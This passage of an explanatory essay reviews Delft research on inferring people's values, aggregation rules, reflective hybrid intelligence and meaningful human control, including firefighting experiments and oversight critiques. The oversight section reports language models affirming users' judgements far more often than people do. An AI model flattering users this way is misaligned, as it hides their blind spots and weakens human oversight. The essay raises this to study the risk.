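| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.4 |

The utilitarian rule gives 0.2 and the egalitarian rule 0.6. If the fifth person's true weight was also 0.2, an honest report would have produced 0.2 under both rules, so the false report changed only the egalitarian result. With *p* = 2, which gives the ordinary average, the false report would have raised the result to 0.36.

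A rule that gives weight to a sincere minority also gives weight to someone who exaggerates, because their reports look the same. Liscio and colleagues recognise that people may mislead their agents and that a single false report can significantly affect an egalitarian result. For future research, they propose working with economists and social scientists on procedures that encourage honesty, and measuring how much dishonesty the system can withstand.

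Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the rules to the estimated rankings of 795 people from the Súdwest-Fryslân survey. Under the utilitarian rule, cost-effectiveness tied for first with nature and landscape, and the other three values tied behind them. The egalitarian rule produced a tie between all five, which does not help a council choose.

They also aggregated people's views on which values were relevant to which options, but neither the utilitarian nor the egalitarian rule was informative. Forty-five percent of people thought leadership was relevant to the municipality taking the lead, the highest share for any combination of value and option. Because no combination reached half, under the utilitarian rule no value counted as relevant to any option. The egalitarian rule gave every combination the same score of 0.5. The ordinary average kept the differences between combinations, which suggests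 that a rule between the two extremes is often more useful.

Someone also has to decide how much each participant counts. In data from 34 European countries, religiosity ranked narrowly ahead of permissiveness under the utilitarian rule when every country counted equally, but permissiveness came first when countries were weighted by population. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave these choices to the decision-maker, and their software can show the result of each. Choosing between the rules is a value judgement, so inferring people's values still leaves a political decision to make.

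### Learning from behaviour alone

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with what people do and looks for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function scores outcomes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system is given this function and learns to behave in ways that earn a high score.

This approach is attractive because acting on a value usually takes more money or effort than stating it. Someone may praise sustainability and never pay for it. Liscio and colleagues accept that people's actions often fall short of their stated values, but object that the same action can have several motives. A household may install solar panels to protect the environment, to save money or for both reasons, and watching the installation won't reveal which.

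They also cite Sören Mindermann and Stuart Armstrong's 2018 argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal both what people want and how rationally they pursue it. Someone who keeps buying lottery tickets may enjoy gambling, or may want money and misjudge the odds. An observer can't tell which without an assumption about how people make decisions.

Stated reasons can help here, but the Delft approach in turn assumes that people weigh their values before they choose and then report them. The survey also doesn't show that reasons are better evidence than behaviour. Residents give up nothing when they divide 100 imaginary points, so the study's "choices" are more like the hypothetical questionnaire answers that the researchers distrust than like buying solar panels.

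Liscio and colleagues suggest combining software that finds values in text with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which the person also gives the system feedback.

### Values written down by a developer

A developer can instead decide which values a system should follow and write them down. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

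Liscio argues against giving AI agents a fixed value system, because it would probably reflect the values of a small and powerful group. It would also fail to account for how people's priorities change with context, as when someone who normally puts freedom before safety puts safety first in a pandemic.

A defender of written values can reply that anyone can read such a document and object to it, whereas few people could check how software ranked their values. People also can't shift a written rule by misreporting their values, and the rule can set limits that hold whatever the majority prefers. The Delft methods also depend on decisions by their developers, who kept five of the 18 values and chose the threshold of 20 motivations.

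The two positions overlap in practice. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to serve what people value, within limits OpenAI sets, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of those values. When the instructions don't cover a situation, a model still has to infer what the person values, and value inference could help it do so within those limits.

### Whether the evidence about people is reliable

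The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people make moral judgements on instinct and find reasons afterwards. If people also make choices this way, the Delft methods replace evidence about someone's choice with a rationalisation of it. Liscio and colleagues set Haidt's view aside in a footnote, saying that they do not aim to model how individuals make moral decisions. They treat valuing as deliberation that can make public participation more legitimate.

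This position is reasonable for a consultation, since a council must justify its energy policy with reasons that residents are willing to defend. It is less convincing for a personal agent that has to predict which decisions its user will be happy with, because the user might sincerely confirm a wrong estimate.

Software can also misread the reasons people give, especially when the subject changes. Liscio tested this with BERT, a language model from 2018, on about 35,000 tweets about seven subjects, including the #MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. The measure was the F1 score, which rewards a model for finding the right labels and penalises it for adding wrong ones:

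| Training | Tested on | Average F1 score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| The same subject | That subject | 73.1 |
| The six other subjects | The remaining subject | 64.8 |
| One subject | The six others | 53.3 |

A model trained on a single subject had learned little that carried over to others, since labelling every tweet as having no moral content would have scored about 46 in the last two tests. Training on several subjects helped considerably. A model trained this way and then on 10% of the tweets about a new subject did about as well as one trained on 90% of those tweets and nothing else. But learning a new subject made the model worse at the old ones.

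Today's language models are far more capable than BERT and probably transfer better, but people disagree about which values a text expresses. In more than half of BERT's errors, at least one annotator had given the same answer. Liscio therefore recommends training models on all the annotators' answers instead of only the majority's, so that minority readings don't count as mistakes.

The researchers' main remedy for errors in the estimates themselves is to let people question them. Liscio and colleagues imagine an online debate about COVID-19 rules in which the estimated values of a participant called Amber differ noticeably from the group's. Her agent investigates whether the list of values leaves out something she cares about, whether the agent misinterpreted her behaviour, or whether she disagrees that her values differ from the group's.

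The agent can ask Amber why she supported a post, or show her which values it found in her arguments. She may correct its estimate of her values, or conclude that it is right and that she is in a minority. She and her agent can also ask other participants to change the process, for example because the language model handles a minority language badly.

In this version, the agent steps in because Amber differs from the group, so people with unusual values would have to explain themselves more often than others. Liscio's thesis changes the example so that agents check every participant's estimate, which is fairer but takes more of people's time. Amber is an invented participant, and the disambiguation study used simulated answers, so it is still unknown how real people respond when software tells them what they value.

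## Whether joint reflection and explanation keep people in control

An agent that has correctly estimated what a person values can still apply those values badly, and the person's priorities may change while the agent works. Jonker and her Delft colleagues therefore want people and agents to keep checking together whether their shared system serves the value it should. They call this reflective hybrid intelligence and propose it as a way to keep people in meaningful control of systems that do much of their work unsupervised.

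### What meaningful human control requires

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which might do harm that no person is properly responsible for. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven named its two conditions tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons. Tracing requires a link between what the system does and at least one person who designs or uses it and understands it both technically and morally.

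In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022) use a thermometer to explain the tracking and tracing conditions. Mercury tracks temperature because it moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity does. Similarly, a system tracks someone's moral reasons if its behaviour varies with those reasons. Tracing fails if the person reading the thermometer doesn't know that mercury expands with heat. A system can meet one condition without the other. Cruise control, for example, is easy to understand, but it will hold its speed past a school unless the driver intervenes.

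To give designers something more concrete, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties from the two conditions:

1. The system has an explicit moral operating domain. Makers of automated cars already specify the roads and conditions a car can handle. They should also specify where and how it ought to operate, and the car should stay within those limits.
2. People and agents have compatible pictures of the task, the situation and each other's abilities. An automated car is dangerous if the driver thinks the car is in control while the car treats the driver as in control.
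3. People have the ability and authority to match their responsibility. Nobody should be responsible for something they have no authority over, or have authority over something they cannot control.
4. Explicit links connect the agent's actions to decisions by people who are aware of their moral responsibility. This means keeping records of decisions about design, use and policy.

The third property rules out the common practice of giving a person the final say but little control, as when a manager signs off on an AI system's hiring recommendations without assessing the candidates. The researchers developed the properties through structured brainstorming and illustrated them with scenarios about cars and hiring, but these scenarios don't show that a system with all four properties would stay under human control.

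### How reflective hybrid intelligence works

Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah (2024) argue in *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* that a person can't keep up with a fraud-detection system that analyses thousands of records a second, and may lose interest if moral questions seldom come up. An AI agent can keep up, but may not understand what a value means in a particular context. If it also changes its own behaviour without involving anyone, people lose the understanding that tracing requires.

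Jonker and colleagues' solution adapts a feedback loop from 2003 that engineers use for self-managing computer systems. Such a system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, drawing on a shared knowledge base throughout. The loop's inventors wanted to relieve people of this work, but the adapted version involves people in every step.

They fill the knowledge base with the three elements of wide reflective equilibrium, a method of moral reasoning that goes back to the philosopher John Rawls. Someone using it compares general moral principles with judgements about particular cases and adjusts either until they fit. For example, a person who believes in equal shares but thinks a hungry family should get more of the food has to revise either the principle or the judgement. The "wide" version adds background theories from science and philosophy,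 which give independent support to the principles or the judgements.

An agent needs all this in a form it can use. Principles can become rules or metrics, and judgements can become a dataset of decisions that people found morally acceptable. The background theories can describe the limits of how people and agents process information. The work then divides roughly as follows:

| Step | Agent | Person |
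|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Collects and filters data, calculates metrics and raises the alarm | Adds information the agent lacks and raises the alarm |
| Analyse | Explains what it has found and checks that the person understands | Explains their concerns and checks that the agent understands |
| Plan | Suggests changes and points out missing expertise | Suggests changes, decides whom or what to add, and has the final say |
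| Execute | Does its part of the plan and watches the effects | Does their part and watches the effects |

During planning, the two also agree on how they will monitor the change. They log their reasoning, even when they conclude that they need no outside expertise. Either can reopen the discussion if the change goes wrong. Jonker and colleagues want designers to repeat the interdependence analysis for every step whenever the system changes.

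The person has the final say because the tracing condition requires somebody to understand the system morally and answer for it, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that only people can bear responsibility. This argument assumes that the person understands the agent's explanations well enough to make their own decision.

### Negotiating fairly

Jonker and colleagues illustrate the loop with the Pocket Negotiator, Jonker's software for negotiators. In the existing version, the user enters both sides' preferences, as far as they are known. The software then plots possible deals on a graph by how much each side would gain, suggests bids and advises whether to accept an offer. But none of its bidding strategies includes a definition of fairness that the software could explain to the user.

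The proposed Reflective Pocket Negotiator is hypothetical, and the researchers have not tested it. A user who wants to negotiate fairly would first choose what fairness means: outcomes in proportion to what each side put in (equity), comparable outcomes for both (equality), or more for the side that needs more (need).

For equality, the program would look for the egalitarian point, which the game theorist Ehud Kalai proposed in 1977. It considers only Pareto-optimal deals, meaning those that nobody can improve for one side without making the other worse off. Among these, it picks the deal that is best for whichever side gets less:

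EP = argmax (*a* ∈ *F*) min (*p* ∈ *P*) *uₚ*(*a*)

Here *F* is the set of Pareto-optimal deals, *P* the set of parties and *uₚ*(*a*) the utility of deal *a* to party *p*, on a scale from 0 to 1. Take three made-up deals:

| Deal | User's utility | Other party's utility | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The egalitarian point is deal B, but if the other party is much poorer, a user who thinks in terms of need may consider C fairer. The program can't infer need from the lowest utility each side would accept, because a desperate person will take almost any deal while a rich one can hold out for a better one. Instead, it would draw a separate line on the graph through the deals that balance the benefits against the two sides' needs, then rotate the graph so that bidding strategies designed for equal utility aim for that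 line.

In the researchers' scenario, the user makes an offer that favours the poorer party, such as C, and is turned down. The agent points out that the other party seems to be steering towards equal outcomes. The user talks to them and realises that the offer has hurt their pride, so the user proposes that the other party also do a side job that would be a real help.

If the job adds 0.3 to the user's utility and takes 0.1 from the other party's, deal C becomes (0.7, 0.7). The other party still gets what they need, both sides gain equally, and the minimum utility is higher than in deal B. Deal C is now the best choice under both ideas of fairness.

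The agent noticed a pattern in the bids, while the user found out the reason and thought of the job. The example illustrates joint reflection well, but it is convenient, since a suitable side job will not always exist. The agent also has to estimate the other party's utilities, and negotiators often hide what they want. If deal B were worth only 0.3 to the other party, C would be the egalitarian point and the agent would have recommended the wrong deal. Jonker and colleagues also assumed that the agent could not follow the conversation between the two parties. A current language model could follow it, so the agent might now do part of the work they gave to the user.

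### Why explanations must run both ways

In this scenario, an agent that only gave explanations would have kept recommending deals that offended the other party. It needed the user to explain what was wrong. Jonker and colleagues expect each side to question the other's explanations and check that its own have been understood.

Ruben Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman have run two experiments at Delft on how explanations affect a team. In the first, reported in *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (2022), 72 people searched for victims with a virtual robot. One version of the robot spoke only when it needed help, another announced what it was doing, and a third also gave its reasons. A fourth gave most reasons only once and said less when time was short.

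People trusted all three talkative robots more than the quiet one, but giving reasons did not raise trust more than announcements alone did. People also relied more on the robot when it gave reasons than when it was quiet, leaving it to rescue more of the victims they had found. The robot's behaviour was otherwise the same in every version, so reasons can make people rely more on a machine that performs no better. Participants could press buttons to tell the robot what they had found or planned to do, and it adjusted its search. They couldn't tell it why, so the experiment tested only the robot's explanations to people.

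*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) reports the second experiment, which tests control more directly. Another 72 people each supervised two agents in simulated burning buildings. The decisions included whether to send firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. The agents predicted how morally sensitive each decision was on a scale from 0 to 6, using formulas based on 54 people's ratings and advice from Rotterdam firefighters. One agent handed over decisions that scored above 3.5, which left 71% of decisions to the participant. The other handed over only those above 5.0, which left 19%. Participants could always take a decision back from the agent or return one to it.

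All participants saw the predicted sensitivity. One group saw only that, a second also saw how much each feature of the situation had contributed to the prediction, and a third also saw the possible consequences of each option.

In *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) noted that designers lacked metrics for human control and asked five experts how to quantify it. In the 2025 experiment they combined five measures, including how well participants understood the agent, whether they intervened at the right times and how responsible they felt. They used the lowest of the five as a participant's control score, reasoning that control is only as good as its weakest part.

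People who saw the possible consequences took back more decisions, especially sensitive ones, but the overall link between type of explanation and behaviour was weak (Cramér's V was 0.086, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1). The researchers had also predicted that explaining consequences would raise the control score, but found no evidence that it did. Scores averaged 47% with the more autonomous agent and 51% with the less autonomous one. The weakest part of the score was most often people's understanding of the agent.

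In the earlier survey, people became uncomfortable with an agent deciding once a decision scored 4.2. The most worrying result for the programme is that when the more autonomous agent kept decisions scoring at least 4.2 for itself, participants took back only 27% of them, even though they could see the score and had a button for stepping in. Only 53% of participants noticed that the two agents differed in how much they handed over.

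The less autonomous agent scored higher partly because it handed over everything above 3.5, which left participants no sensitive decisions to miss. The experiment didn't measure whether people made better decisions than the agents. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on how many victims the team rescued. The participants were mostly young and highly educated, and were recruited from the university and the researchers' own contacts. Professional firefighters might intervene more often.

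Verhagen's doctoral thesis, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (2026), brings this work together and concludes that people take on greater moral responsibility when agents explain consequences. This fairly describes their behaviour, but people can take more responsibility without having more control. Verhagen also reports first evidence that people judge an agent's trustworthiness more accurately when they act jointly with it, which is encouraging for an approach built on joint work.

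Turning explanations into conversations may make people rely on AI too much. Delft researcher He and co-author Aishwarya compared two ways of explaining an AI system, a conversational assistant and a dashboard, in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025). People who used the assistant understood the system better and trusted it more. But both groups clearly relied on the AI too much, and a version of the assistant based on large language models made this worse. The researchers suspect that both kinds of explanation leave people thinking they understand more than they do.

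An agent that could tell when someone trusted it too much might correct this, for example by asking them to explain the decision back. The Centre is still working on how agents can detect such excess trust. AcademicTransfer's *PhD Position*, a 2025 vacancy at Delft, is for research on how AI can track a person's trust as it develops during a task. Researchers usually measure trust with questionnaires at fixed moments.

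### Whether people are reliable overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight, but Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, calls it an "important yet unreliable safeguard". Research has repeatedly found that having a professional oversee an AI system is not enough to prevent biased decisions. Banks argues that good oversight depends on relationships between people, because professionals develop their judgement by consulting and disagreeing with colleagues. AI may weaken those relationships. One study Banks cites found that leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did, and that users preferred the models that did this.

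Flattery is a particular problem for joint reflection. Jonker and colleagues hope that an agent will show people their moral blind spots, but an agent that readily agrees with people won't do this. The reflection might then only make them more confident in a poor decision.

In *Sensemaking AI*, Comes (2026) of TU Delft raises another objection. After reviewing 101 articles on human-centred AI, Comes argues that the field assumes idealised situations and pays too little attention to time pressure, high stakes and moral dilemmas, under which people overlook information or fail to act on it. Comes thinks this puts meaningful human control at risk. The reflective loop seems open to the same criticism, since a driver who has to take over a car within seconds has no time to discuss values. Joint reflection could still help people set the car's limits beforehand or revise them after an accident.

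Comes adds that AI systems influence what people notice by filtering and ordering information. In the reflective loop, the agent does much of the filtering, so it partly determines what the person reflects on.

Reflective equilibrium also doesn't determine what people should decide. Two people can use it carefully and reach different conclusions, and it has no rule for which to revise when a principle and a judgement conflict. In the negotiation example, the user chose need over equality. Jonker and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no "quasi-algorithmic procedures", but they value it because it makes people's justifications open to others.

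They answer both objections by attaching fixed duties to the person's decision. The person and the agent must check the agreed indicators regularly, follow a clear procedure when either contests something, and log their reasons. The agent does the monitoring that people are bad at, and the person is supposed to have the ability to decide as well as the authority.

This is a good reply to the complaint about procedure. No accepted formula exists for weighing need against equality, and a record of reasons at least gives others something to challenge. It is less convincing on reliability. The firefighting agents already did the monitoring and showed people which decisions were sensitive, yet people let most of those decisions pass. They had neither the regular checks nor the two-way discussion that Jonker and colleagues propose. These might have helped, but that needs testing.

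### Reflection in a learning organisation

*Towards Hybrid Intelligence in Learning Organizations*, a 2025 paper by Jonker, Stephanie Tan and two colleagues, applies the idea to a real workplace, the Dutch Legal Desk. Advisers there help people with questions about work, family, housing and other matters. New advisers need at least a year and a half to become experienced. Much of what they learn comes from hallway conversations and chat messages, and the organisation loses that knowledge when people leave.

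Under the proposal, new advisers would use an AI system that suggests legal advice. The system would learn from how they use it, and experienced advisers would meet to discuss and correct it. Tan and colleagues adopt six existing principles for designing intelligent organisations and add two of their own, human oversight and collaborative reflection.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the need for oversight with the case of a client who wanted to stay in the Netherlands after breaking up with a Dutch partner. She was considering reporting the breakup to the immigration authorities herself. Because her residence permit was still valid, the adviser recommended that she concentrate on finding a job, which would help her extend her stay. This is a good example of practical judgement, but they don't compare it with what an AI system would have advised.

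The work proposes measurements but reports none, so it doesn't test reflective hybrid intelligence. For oversight, Tan and colleagues suggest counting how often people intervene and recording why. For reflection, they suggest measuring the number and size of the changes that discussions lead to. Independent experts would also have to judge whether the interventions and changes were right, because frequent interventions could mean either that the advisers are attentive or that the system is bad, and a change can make the system worse.

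Tan and colleagues warn that a system may adapt too much to certain users, creating an echo chamber of people and AI. They expect reflection by several people to prevent this. The Legal Desk could test that expectation by comparing teams that reflect together with teams whose members correct the system individually.

In her 2025 keynote, Jonker promised to show how organisations can build reflective systems that seek to make AI-driven decisions fairer. The Centre has since helped fund work on conversational agents that support reflection, including *Why This and Not That?* (2026), which covers collaborative reflection in conversations about a decision. For *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), researchers asked people whether such an agent's questions had helped them to combine "head, heart, and gut". Those ratings can show whether people felt that the agent helped them think, but not whether they would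 notice when it was wrong.
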